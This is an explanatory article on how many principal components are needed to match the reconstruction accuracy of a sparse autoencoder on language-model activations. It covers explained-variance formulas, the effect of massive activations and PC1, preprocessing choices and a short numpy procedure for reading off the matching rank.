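# How Many Principal Components Match the Active Latents of a Sparse Autoencoder?

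## The two methods and what is counted in each

Principal component analysis (PCA) and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) both approximate a long vector of numbers as a weighted sum of a few directions. PCA is a statistical method that goes back to Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling in the early twentieth century, and people use it across the sciences to compress data. An SAE is a small neural network. Since about 2023, researchers have trained SAEs on the internal states of language models, hoping to split those states into parts that a person can understand. Because both methods add up directions, we can ask how many each one needs for the same accuracy, but the numbers people quote for PCA and for SAEs are counts of different things.

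### Activations, and why anyone would rebuild one

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Between one layer and the next, the model holds a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer takes a linear projection of this vector as input and adds its output to the vector. The vector is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Its dimension $d$ is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a common test subject, has $d = 768$.

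Looking at those 768 numbers one at a time is not very informative. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis: one could rotate the whole space, rotate the model's weight matrices to match, and get the same behaviour, so there is no particular reason for coordinate 412 to mean anything. Individual neurons inside the layers are often no better. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Hence the wish to write an activation as a sum of a few directions that might each mean one thing. (There is also the plainer motive of compression. If 50 numbers are enough to rebuild a vector of 768, most of the vector was redundant, and that is worth knowing whether or not the 50 numbers mean anything.)

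Any such reconstruction needs a score. Write $x$ for an activation, $\hat{x}$ for its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ for the mean activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. Zero means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the method does no better than giving the mean for every token. Explained variance is 1 minus FVU. This is the definition that Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use for SAEs. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, report the same kind of ratio as a normalized mean squared error. It applies equally well to PCA, which is what makes a comparison possible at all, though in many models a single direction holds most of the variance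 and can flatter both methods.

### PCA and its exact error curve

To run PCA, one collects a large sample of activations, subtracts the mean and computes the covariance matrix $S$. This is a $d \times d$ table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the covariance between coordinates $i$ and $j$. For any unit vector $a$, the variance of the activations along $a$ is $a^\top S a$. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show how to find the direction where this is largest: maximising $a^\top S a$ under the constraint $a^\top a = 1$ leads to the equation $Sa = \lambda a$. So the best direction is an eigenvector of $S$, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along it. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, PC1. The second is the direction of greatest variance among those orthogonal to PC1, and so on until there are $d$ of them,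 $u_1, \dots, u_d$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$. (Jolliffe and Cadima reserve the words "principal component" for the coordinates along these directions. Much of the machine learning literature uses them for the directions themselves.)

Rank-$r$ PCA keeps the first $r$ directions and drops the rest:

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + \sum_{i=1}^{r} \big(u_i^\top (x - \bar{x})\big)\, u_i .$$

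The error on a token is whatever its activation had along the dropped directions. Those directions are orthogonal, so by Pythagoras the squared errors along them simply add, and the average squared error along $u_i$ is $\lambda_i$. Dividing by the total variance gives

$$\text{FVU}(r) = \frac{\lambda_{r+1} + \dots + \lambda_d}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d} .$$

This formula gives the PCA curve at every rank from one eigenvalue computation, without reconstructing any activations. In an example from Jolliffe and Cadima, with nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, the first two components account for 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance, so the formula gives an FVU of 0.212 at rank 1 and 0.045 at rank 2. Going from rank $r$ to rank $r+1$ adds a direction without changing the earlier ones, so the curve cannot rise.

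No other fixed set of $r$ directions captures more variance than the first $r$ principal components. Any $r$-dimensional subspace through the mean captures variance $\sum_i w_i \lambda_i$, where $w_i$ is the squared length of the projection of $u_i$ onto the subspace. Each $w_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to $r$. The sum is therefore largest when the $r$ biggest eigenvalues get weight 1 and all others get weight 0, which is the PCA solution. Changing the encoder would not help either, because if every reconstruction has to lie in one $r$-dimensional subspace, the closest available point to $x$ is its projection, which PCA already uses.

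The guarantee covers only the activations used to compute $S$. In *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026) study data from mixed sources, such as different hospitals or climate regions, and find that the leading components can explain substantially less variance in a source that was left out of the fit. The same could happen when someone fits PCA on encyclopedia text and tests it on computer code. On new data, the eigenvalue formula gives only an estimate, and getting the actual figure requires projecting the new activations onto the components.

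### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE learns a large set of directions but allows only a few of them to contribute to each token, whereas PCA looks for a small set that serves every token. The intuition, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Position*, is that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while any single item contains very few.

The network has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a vector $z$ of $m$ coefficients, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an activation:

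$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j .$$

The vectors $d_j$ are the columns of the decoder matrix and form the dictionary. A latent, which many papers call a "feature", is one unit of this network, with one coefficient $z_j$ and one direction $d_j$. The width $m$ is the total number of latents, usually several times $d$ or more. Delisle and Tan train most of their SAEs with $m = 4d$, which gives 3,072 latents for GPT-2. The pretrained GPT-2 SAEs in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000, or roughly 43 per dimension. Because there are more directions than dimensions, the $d_j$ cannot all be orthogonal, and the training does not require them to be.

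L0 is the number of latents with a nonzero coefficient, averaged over tokens. Without a constraint, training would increase L0, because more active latents improve the fit. The function $\sigma$ and the training loss limit L0, and there are three common ways to choose them.

The oldest design uses the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and adds a penalty $\lambda \sum_j |z_j|$ to the squared reconstruction error ($\lambda$ is a weight that the researcher picks, not an eigenvalue). The sum is the L1 norm of $z$. Unlike L0, it gives a usable gradient, but it also penalizes the size of each coefficient, which makes the coefficients too small and reconstruction worse. A network could also reduce the penalty without becoming any sparser by shrinking every $z_j$ and lengthening every $d_j$ to compensate, so Bricken and colleagues hold each $d_j$ at unit length.

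The TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is just the squared error. L0 is equal to $k$ by construction. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU, which would zero any negative values among the $k$, but they report that the $k$ largest values are almost always positive.

JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, gives every latent its own threshold $\theta_j$. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. This addresses a problem with plain ReLU. A latent's input can be high when the thing it detects is present, and low but sometimes still positive when it is absent. ReLU lets these false positives through, and lowering the bias to remove them reduces the values of true detections by the same amount. A threshold can remove the false positives without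 reducing those values. The loss penalises L0 directly, but L0 changes in steps and has no useful gradient with respect to $\theta_j$, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the thresholds with an approximate gradient.

A TopK SAE has the same number of active latents on every token, while the L0 of a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is a mean across tokens. A JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 60 may have 20 active latents on one token and 150 on another.

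### The sparsity-fidelity frontier

Other things equal, an SAE with fewer active latents reconstructs its input less well, so a single FVU doesn't mean much. Researchers therefore train SAEs at different sparsities and plot FVU against L0. The curve of best results is the sparsity-fidelity frontier. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) recommend covering L0 from 20 to 200, the range where earlier work had found the most interpretable latents, and they train SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The frontier also depends on how the SAE is designed and trained. At 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues get a better frontier from TopK than from ReLU. With about 131,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 9B model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues find JumpReLU at least as good as TopK.

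Each frontier describes SAEs of a single width and is close to meaningless unless that width is stated. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with infinitely many latents, which could place one at every point of the space and reconstruct any activation perfectly with $k = 1$, while revealing nothing about the model. Real SAEs are nowhere near that limit, but a wider dictionary generally has a lower FVU at the same L0, and L0 does not reflect the added width.

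### Shared directions and per-token directions

Here are the two counts side by side.

| | Rank-$r$ PCA | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Directions available in all | $r$ | $m$, the width |
| Directions in use on one token | the same $r$ every time | $k$, a new selection for each token |
| Angles between directions | always 90° | anything |
| Coefficients | positive or negative | zero or positive |
| Needed to write down one token | $r$ numbers | $k$ numbers, plus which $k$ latents they belong to |

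With $r = k = 64$ on GPT-2, the first two rows are both 64 for PCA. For an SAE of the width that Delisle and Tan use, they are 3,072 and 64. PCA stores its directions as 64 × 768, or about 49,000, numbers (plus the mean), while the SAE's encoder and decoder matrices together hold about 4.7 million.

A toy example shows how much the counts can differ. Suppose a text consists of three equally frequent tokens, "cat", "Paris" and "seven", and that activations lie in a six-dimensional space with six orthogonal unit directions. The activation on "cat" is always a mixture of directions 1 and 2, on "Paris" of 3 and 4, and on "seven" of 5 and 6. The two coefficients in each mixture vary with context, and each is independently 1 or 3 with equal probability. An SAE with six latents and $k = 2$ reconstructs every activation exactly, with an L0 of 2 and an FVU of 0, and uses six directions over the whole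 text.

PCA on the same activations finds two eigenvalues of 3 and four of 1/3. By the formula, FVU is 18% at rank 2 and still 4.5% at rank 5, and it reaches zero only at rank 6. So PCA needs six components to match two active latents, and there is no contradiction with PCA being optimal: the SAE's reconstructions never had to lie in one two-dimensional subspace. (The random strengths matter here. If each of the three tokens had one unchanging activation, there would be only three distinct points, three points always lie in a plane, and two principal components would fit them perfectly. Anyone testing this on a handful of activations will get a misleadingly good score for PCA.)

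FVU weights all variance equally, but some of it may affect the language model's predictions more than the rest. Researchers therefore also measure how a reconstruction changes the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over tokens. They replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at one layer, run the later layers as usual and record how much the loss rises. Delisle and Tan call this increase the splice cost.

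The matching rank is the number of principal components PCA needs to reach the same FVU, or the same loss, as an SAE of known width and L0. The two measures may give different ranks. A matching rank far above L0 might mean that the SAE's latents follow real structure in the model, or it might only reflect the SAE's freedom to use a different set of directions on each token. Anyone who runs the comparison has to distinguish these explanations.

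## Preparing the activations and defining explained variance

The PCA and SAE curves are both computed from a sample of activations, and they depend on which texts the sample comes from, whether it includes the first token of each text, whether tokens with extreme values are removed or the rest rescaled, and which formula defines explained variance. These choices can change the scores by a factor of ten or more, because in many language models a few tokens account for nearly all the variance.

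### Massive activations

In a trained language model, a few coordinates of the activation can take enormous values, called massive activations, at a few tokens. According to *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), the activations at these tokens have a norm (vector length) ten to a hundred times larger than any other token's. Massive activations often occur at the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan trace them to early feed-forward layers and connect them with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention from later layers largely regardless of their content.

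Variance is an average of squared distances, so it is very sensitive to such tokens. A token 50 times as far from the mean as an ordinary one contributes 2,500 times as much. If one token in a hundred is that far out, those tokens account for about 96% of the variance. When their activations also point in nearly the same direction, that direction becomes PC1.

Delisle and Tan measured the effect in ten models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They took activations from the middle of each model (layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2, layer 14 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B) on five million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut each text entry at 128 tokens, kept special tokens such as the start-of-text marker, and left out padding. They subtracted the mean of all five million activations, computed PC1 from the first 50,000, and trained TopK SAEs with $k = 64$. The table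 gives their results for nine of the models on 200,000 test tokens. The rank-1 PCA column is 1 minus PC1's share.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU, rank-1 PCA | FVU, SAE | FVU outside PC1, SAE | Ratio of the two SAE figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.307 | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.224 | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.181 | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
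| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.069 | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.045 | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.038 | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.033 | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.032 | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0011 | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 891.5 |

The problem tends to be worst in the middle of the model. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 5% of the variance at the embedding, 21% after layer 1 and 93% after layer 3. Its share stays above 87% up to layer 8 and falls to 45% at layer 10. In copies of the model with random, untrained weights, PC1 accounts for about 5% everywhere, so training produces the dominant direction.

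### Splitting FVU along PC1

The last column of the table follows almost exactly from the second. Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the error on one token and $u_1$ for the unit vector along PC1. The part of $e$ along $u_1$ is at right angles to the remainder, $e_\perp$, so $\|e\|^2 = (u_1^\top e)^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2$. Let $V$ be the total variance and $w_1$ the share of it along PC1. Then PC1 has variance $w_1 V$, and all other directions together have $(1 - w_1)V$. Averaging over tokens and dividing by $V$ gives

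$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1 \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(u_1^\top e)^2}{w_1 V} + (1 - w_1) \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|e_\perp\|^2}{(1 - w_1) V} .$$

The first fraction is the FVU on PC1 and the second is the FVU outside PC1, so

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}} .$$

This much is exact. In addition, the SAEs in the table rebuild PC1 almost perfectly: Delisle and Tan find that errors along PC1 make up less than 0.3% of the total error. The first term is therefore negligible, which leaves

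$$\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1} .$$

In GPT-2, $w_1$ is 0.9685, so the factor $1/(1 - w_1)$ is about 32. The SAE explains 99.6% of the total variance (an FVU of 0.0044), but multiplying by 32 gives an FVU of 0.141 outside PC1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor is about 890, and the SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

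On the same data, rank-1 PCA explains 96.9% of the variance in GPT-2 and 99.89% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Its FVU outside PC1 is exactly 1 in both models because it reconstructs nothing there. In Qwen, 64 latents account for two-thirds of the variance outside PC1, but this improvement is easy to miss in the total explained variance, which rises only from 99.89% to 99.96%.

Including PC1 also distorts comparisons between models. By total FVU, Qwen-2.5-7B's SAE is the best of the nine and Gemma-2-9B's is the worst. By FVU outside PC1, Qwen's is the worst and Gemma-2-9B's is in the middle.

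The matching rank is less sensitive to PC1 than these examples suggest. PCA of rank 1 or higher makes no error along PC1, and these SAEs make very little, so switching from total FVU to FVU outside PC1 multiplies both scores by nearly the same factor. The two curves therefore still meet at about the same rank, if we count PC1 as a component. But including PC1 can change the rank needed to reach a fixed target such as "99% of variance explained", which a single component meets in Qwen-2.5-7B.

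### How SAEs use latents to rebuild PC1

A single latent pointing along PC1 could reconstruct that component, or two latents if the coefficient has to take both signs. The TopK SAEs of Delisle and Tan use many more. In GPT-2, 1.4% of tokens have an extreme norm, and on those tokens about 63 of the 64 active latents have a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1. That threshold is low, but a random direction in 768 dimensions would average only 0.0013. The count on extreme-norm tokens is also about 63 in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On ordinary tokens it drops to 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 27 in Qwen, which leaves fewer than 40 latents for everything else.

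Training permits this because the TopK loss includes only reconstruction error. Suppose a token's activation has length $a$ and lies exactly along PC1. One latent in that direction reconstructs it with coefficient $a$. Two latents that lean 60° away from PC1 on opposite sides also reconstruct it, each with coefficient $a$, because each contributes $a/2$ along PC1 and their sideways parts cancel. Both solutions have zero error and fit within the limit of 64 latents, so the loss does not favour the simpler one. An L1 penalty would, because the coefficients add up to $2a$ in the second solution and only $a$ in the first. More latents allow endless variations, and SAEs trained from different random starting points arrive at different ones.

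*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examined latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens in Google's Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Many of these latents come in antipodal pairs, with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, so it needs two latents to cover both halves of a line. One such pair reconstructs most of PC1, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. At layer 12, SAEs with other widths and L0 values also have latents aligned with PC1, but not significantly more of them. Opposite latents should rarely be active together, so the pair probably adds about one active latent per token. This fits the results of Delisle and Tan, whose SAE for Gemma 2 2B has two latents closely aligned with PC1, while their SAEs for the other nine models have one or none.

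### Removing PC1 and restoring it

Delisle and Tan propose to handle PC1 separately. They subtract from each centred activation its component along $u_1$, train the SAE on what is left, and afterwards add the original component and the mean back:

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + \big(u_1^\top (x - \bar{x})\big)\, u_1 + \text{SAE}(x_\perp), \qquad x_\perp = (x - \bar{x}) - \big(u_1^\top (x - \bar{x})\big)\, u_1 .$$

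(Putting it back matters because most of these models predict text much worse without it.) FVU outside PC1 fell in all nine models in the table. It fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B (from 0.330 to 0.218), by 4.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, and by between 0.8% and 2.2% in the other seven.

The new SAEs have a small advantage because they use 64 latents plus one coefficient for PC1. Delisle and Tan therefore repeated the training with 63 latents for four of the models. Qwen kept 99.4% of its improvement, and GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B kept between 68% and 80%. In Qwen, two-thirds of the reduction in error came from the extreme-norm tokens, where the freed latents could encode other information. The reduction in GPT-2 was much smaller, and 84% of it came from ordinary tokens.

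Retraining the SAE seems worthwhile for a comparison with PCA in a model like Qwen-2.5-7B. In most of the other models, retraining makes little difference to FVU, so computing an existing SAE's FVU outside PC1 is enough. Removing PC1 leaves the other principal components unchanged, with the old second component becoming the first. Whichever SAE is used, PC1 has to count as one coefficient for both the SAE and PCA, or for neither.

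### First tokens and extreme-norm tokens

A more common approach is to leave the extreme tokens out. Often this means dropping the first token of each sequence, but that works only in some models. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 on different selections of tokens, with these shares of the variance:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
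| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first position solves the problem in GPT-2 and Llama. It has almost no effect in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, because later tokens also have massive activations. The Gemma row may reflect how the code defines "first position". It uses position zero in the array, which is usually not the start-of-text token if the tokenizer adds padding on the left.

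Adding or omitting the start-of-text token can change how much variance PC1 explains. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B without the token, PC1 explained 91% of the variance after they dropped the first position, compared with 3% when the token was included. In Gemma-2-2B, omitting the token lowered PC1's share to 9% before they dropped any positions.

Context length also has an effect, since shorter texts contain a larger share of first tokens. Delisle and Tan scored a released Pythia-160M SAE on contexts of 128, 512 and 2,049 tokens. Its total FVU appeared to get five times worse, rising from 0.024 to 0.063 to 0.119, but its FVU outside PC1 improved slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178.

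*Deep Latents, Long Memory* instead excludes tokens by norm in five models. Its rule removes at most 0.9% of tokens in Pythia-160M and at most 0.4% in the others. In four models, the rule changes explained variance by less than 0.03. The exception is Qwen3-8B, where the excluded tokens account for essentially all of the SAE's error in layers 6 to 15.

So extreme tokens can distort a score in either direction. If an SAE was trained on them, it usually reconstructs them well, which makes its total FVU look very small. An SAE trained without them may reconstruct them so badly that their error dominates the total. This happens with Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs trained with extreme norms filtered out. In tests by Delisle and Tan, its layer-7 SAE with $k = 50$ has a total FVU of 1.02 on all tokens, but 0.24 without 0.8% of them. FVU exceeds 1 whenever the squared error is larger than the variance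 (*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, 2026).

Removing 0.8% of the tokens changes the matching rank at layer 18. On all tokens, PC1 explains 99.1% of the variance, so rank-1 PCA has an FVU of 0.009. The SAE with $k = 50$ has a higher FVU, 0.225, so its matching rank is 1. After the removal, PC1 explains only 2.5% of the variance while the SAE explains 67%, so PCA would need many more components to match the SAE.

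Leaving extreme tokens out of training improves an SAE's reconstruction of the remaining tokens only slightly. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE without tokens whose norm exceeded ten times the median. On the remaining tokens, its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.0930, compared with 0.0944 for a standard SAE. On all tokens, its FVU was 3.5, compared with 0.0043 for the standard SAE. The standard SAE therefore explains 99.6% of the variance when the extreme tokens are included and 90.6% when they are excluded.

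### Centring

PCA and FVU both measure distances from a mean, and extreme tokens shift that mean. In the GPT-2 figures above, the standard SAE's FVU on ordinary tokens is 0.094 in total and 0.136 outside the old PC1. By the splitting formula, roughly 30% of these tokens' measured variance must lie along the old PC1, but a PC1 recomputed without first positions holds only 3.9%. The mean probably still included the extreme tokens, which would shift it along the old PC1 and add the same offset to every ordinary token. Recomputing the mean after filtering tokens avoids this offset.

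Some authors do not centre the activations at all. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reports "explained variance" on uncentred activations and notes that this is the fraction of the activations' squared norm that the SAE recovers. The denominator is $\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2$, which equals the variance plus $\|\bar{x}\|^2$. If these two terms are equal, an SAE with an FVU of 0.2 explains 80% of the variance in the usual sense but scores 90%, and a method that outputs the mean for every token scores 50% rather than zero.

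### Normalising each token

Another option is to rescale the activations so that extreme tokens are no longer extreme. Gao and colleagues do this for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs by subtracting the average of each activation's coordinates and dividing the result by its norm.

For one of these SAEs, Delisle and Tan find that FVU outside PC1 is 10.9 times total FVU in the original space but only 1.03 times in the normalised space. After normalisation, all tokens count about equally in the score, but it measures a different quantity from the FVU of the original activations. Returning to the original space also requires storing two more numbers per token, its norm and its coordinate average.

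This preparation explains much of the variation among released SAEs. The median ratio of FVU outside PC1 to total FVU is 98.8 for Qwen Scope on all tokens, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 1.5 for the Pythia SAEs. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, it is between 1.02 and 1.05. Both Gemma Scope releases and Llama Scope leave out start and end tokens, which helps, but evidently not enough for Gemma Scope 2. Individual layers can also be worse than the median. In Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, the ratio is 1.04 at layer 9 and 1.56 at layer 21.

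Whitening rescales every principal component to roughly equal variance before training. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this lowered FVU outside PC1 by 39.4%, slightly more than removing PC1 did in the same experiment (37.6%, with 64 coefficients in total), but it raised total FVU to 2.4 times the standard value. Which method is better therefore depends on whether one measures FVU outside PC1 or total FVU.

### Competing formulas for explained variance

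Even with identical activations and identical reconstructions, two people can report different explained variance. Stefan Heimersheim, a research scientist at Apollo Research, ran into this when comparing SAEs for Pythia-70M with a simple clustering method, and described two formulas in use:

$$\text{FVU}_A = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \|x_n - \hat{x}_n\|^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \|x_n - \bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \text{FVU}_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\|x_n - \hat{x}_n\|^2}{\|x_n - \bar{x}\|^2} .$$

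Formula A is the usual FVU. Formula B computes a ratio for each token and then averages the ratios. At the time, SAEBench and the software library SAELens used B.

Heimersheim had computed the clustering scores with formula A but taken the SAE scores from SAEBench, which used a different formula. By those scores, clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match it. Heimersheim had also forgotten to subtract the mean. Fixing that lowered one clustering score from 80.4% to 72.0% and another from 88.9% to 85.7%. With the mean subtracted and formula A used for both methods, clustering explained 72–87% of the variance, less than the better SAEs. Heimersheim considered the mismatched formulas the more serious error.

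How far A and B disagree depends on the data. Heimersheim found them roughly proportional across SAEs within a layer, with a different ratio in each layer, and suggested that this should hold if a method does equally well near the mean and far from it. Massive activations break that condition. Suppose 99 ordinary tokens each have a squared distance of 4 from the mean and a squared error of 0.8, and one extreme token has a squared distance of 10,000 and a squared error of 10. Formula A gives an FVU of 0.009 and formula B gives 0.198, so the explained variance is 99% under A and 80% under B. B is less sensitive to extreme tokens, but a token very close to the mean can have an extremely large ratio of squared error to squared distance. B also suits PCA poorly, because the eigenvalue formula gives only $\text{FVU}_A$ and the first $r$ principal components need not be the best $r$ directions under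 B.

Two further variants are in circulation. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \text{Var}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)}{\sum_i \text{Var}(x_i)},$$

where $i$ runs over coordinates and each variance is over tokens. Because the numerator is the variance of the error and not its mean square, a reconstruction that is off by the same vector on every token loses nothing. PCA has no such offset on the data used to fit it, so the formula can only help the SAE. The other variant, which Heimersheim also mentions, computes FVU for each coordinate and averages the results. That gives a coordinate with almost no variance as much weight as one with massive activations, and the score changes if one rotates the space.

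### Settings to report

For a matching rank or an FVU to be comparable with anyone else's, a report should state:

- the model, the layer, and whether the activations come from before or after a normalisation step (in Pythia-160M, PC1 has 64% of the variance just before the final normalisation and 6% just after it);
- the corpus, the context length, and whether the tokenizer added a start-of-text token;
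- which positions, special tokens and extreme norms were left out, what percentage of tokens that removed, and whether it applied to fitting, to scoring or to both;
- which tokens the mean and the principal components come from;
- any rescaling, whether the authors undid it before scoring, and how many extra numbers per token that took;
- the formula for explained variance, written out;
- PC1's share of the variance on the scored tokens, with FVU outside PC1 next to total FVU;
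- the SAE's width and L0, and whether PC1 counts towards the number of coefficients.

PCA and the SAE should share these settings wherever they apply to both. If a paper reports only total FVU and $w_1$, dividing the total FVU by $1 - w_1$ estimates the missing figure, as long as the SAE was trained on the extreme tokens and reconstructs PC1 well.

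## Drawing both variance curves and finding the matching rank

Finding a matching rank requires plotting PCA's FVU against the number of components and the SAEs' FVU against L0, both on the same activations. The computation takes little time. Delisle and Tan report that scoring their linear baselines and measuring the loss together took between 2 and 28 minutes per model.

### The procedure

To fit PCA, we compute the mean and covariance matrix of a large sample of activations, then all $d$ eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The sample must be much larger than $d$, because $N$ activations span at most $N - 1$ dimensions around their mean. With only 500 activations from GPT-2, 499 components would reconstruct all 500 perfectly, and the curve would not measure how well PCA reconstructs activations from other text. Delisle and Tan fit PCA on one million activations, for models with $d$ up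 to 4,096, and Karvonen and colleagues use 200 million. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so it helps to draw the sample from many documents. Massive activations also make it sensible to accumulate the covariance in 64-bit arithmetic.

**Score PCA on held-out tokens.** One pass over the test activations gives every rank at once. Let $c_i$ be the average squared coefficient of the test activations along the $i$-th component, measured from the training mean:

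$$c_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(u_i^\top (x - \bar{x}))^2\big].$$

Dropping component $i$ adds exactly $c_i$ to PCA's error. If $r$ counts the components after PC1, the FVU outside PC1 is

$$\text{FVU}(r) = \frac{c_{r+2} + \dots + c_d}{c_2 + \dots + c_d}.$$

This is the eigenvalue formula with test variances in place of the eigenvalues.

The SAEs, whether newly trained or pretrained, should share one width and cover a range of L0. The SAEBench suite is a good template. For each width, Karvonen and colleagues target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, and they train every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. L0 should be measured on the test tokens, since it can differ from the value on the SAE's label. When Delisle and Tan ran one Gemma Scope SAE with a nominal L0 of 100 on Wikipedia text, it had 114 active latents per token.

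The choice of text can bias the comparison when using a released SAE. On WikiText, a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 81.5, leaves 25.7% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Delisle and Tan trained their own SAE on WikiText for the next layer, and it leaves only 20.8% unexplained with 9,216 latents, 64 of them active. Training on WikiText probably accounts for a large part of the difference. A PCA fit on WikiText would have the same advantage over the released SAE, which would make the matching rank too low.

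**Read across.** Put both curves on one plot, with coefficients per token on a logarithmic horizontal axis. From each SAE's point, go horizontally to the PCA curve and read off the rank. In code, with `fvu_sae` as the SAE's FVU outside PC1 (using the same mean and the same PC1):

```
mu = X_fit.mean(0)
lam, U = np.linalg.eigh(np.cov(X_fit, rowvar=False))
U = U[:, ::-1]                              # largest eigenvalue first
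c = (((X_test - mu) @ U) ** 2).mean(0)
fvu = 1 - np.cumsum(c[1:]) / c[1:].sum()    # leaves PC1 out
rank = np.argmax(fvu <= fvu_sae) + 1        # components after PC1
```

The PCA curve is usually flat where the two curves meet, so a small change in the SAE's FVU can move the matching rank by dozens of components. It is worth repeating the reading for several SAE training seeds.

### Fixed PCA and SAEs at 64 coefficients

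Delisle and Tan measured one point on the PCA curve for each of nine models, but did not draw the full curve. Their fixed PCA uses the 64 components after PC1. The SAEs are standard TopK with $k = 64$, and the figures are FVU outside PC1.

| Model | SAE width | Fixed PCA, 64 components | SAE, 64 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 0.439 | 0.151 |
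| GPT-2 | 3,072 | 0.545 | 0.141 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 0.660 | 0.229 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9,216 | 0.523 | 0.207 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 0.522 | 0.210 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14,336 | 0.595 | 0.316 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 0.745 | 0.282 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16,384 | 0.693 | 0.247 |

PCA leaves between 1.9 times (Qwen) and 3.9 times (GPT-2) as much variance unexplained as the SAE. The comparison is slightly generous to PCA, which gets PC1 free and then another 64 components, while the SAE has to rebuild PC1 from its 64 latents. (A version of PCA that chooses its 64 components separately for each token closes part of the gap.)

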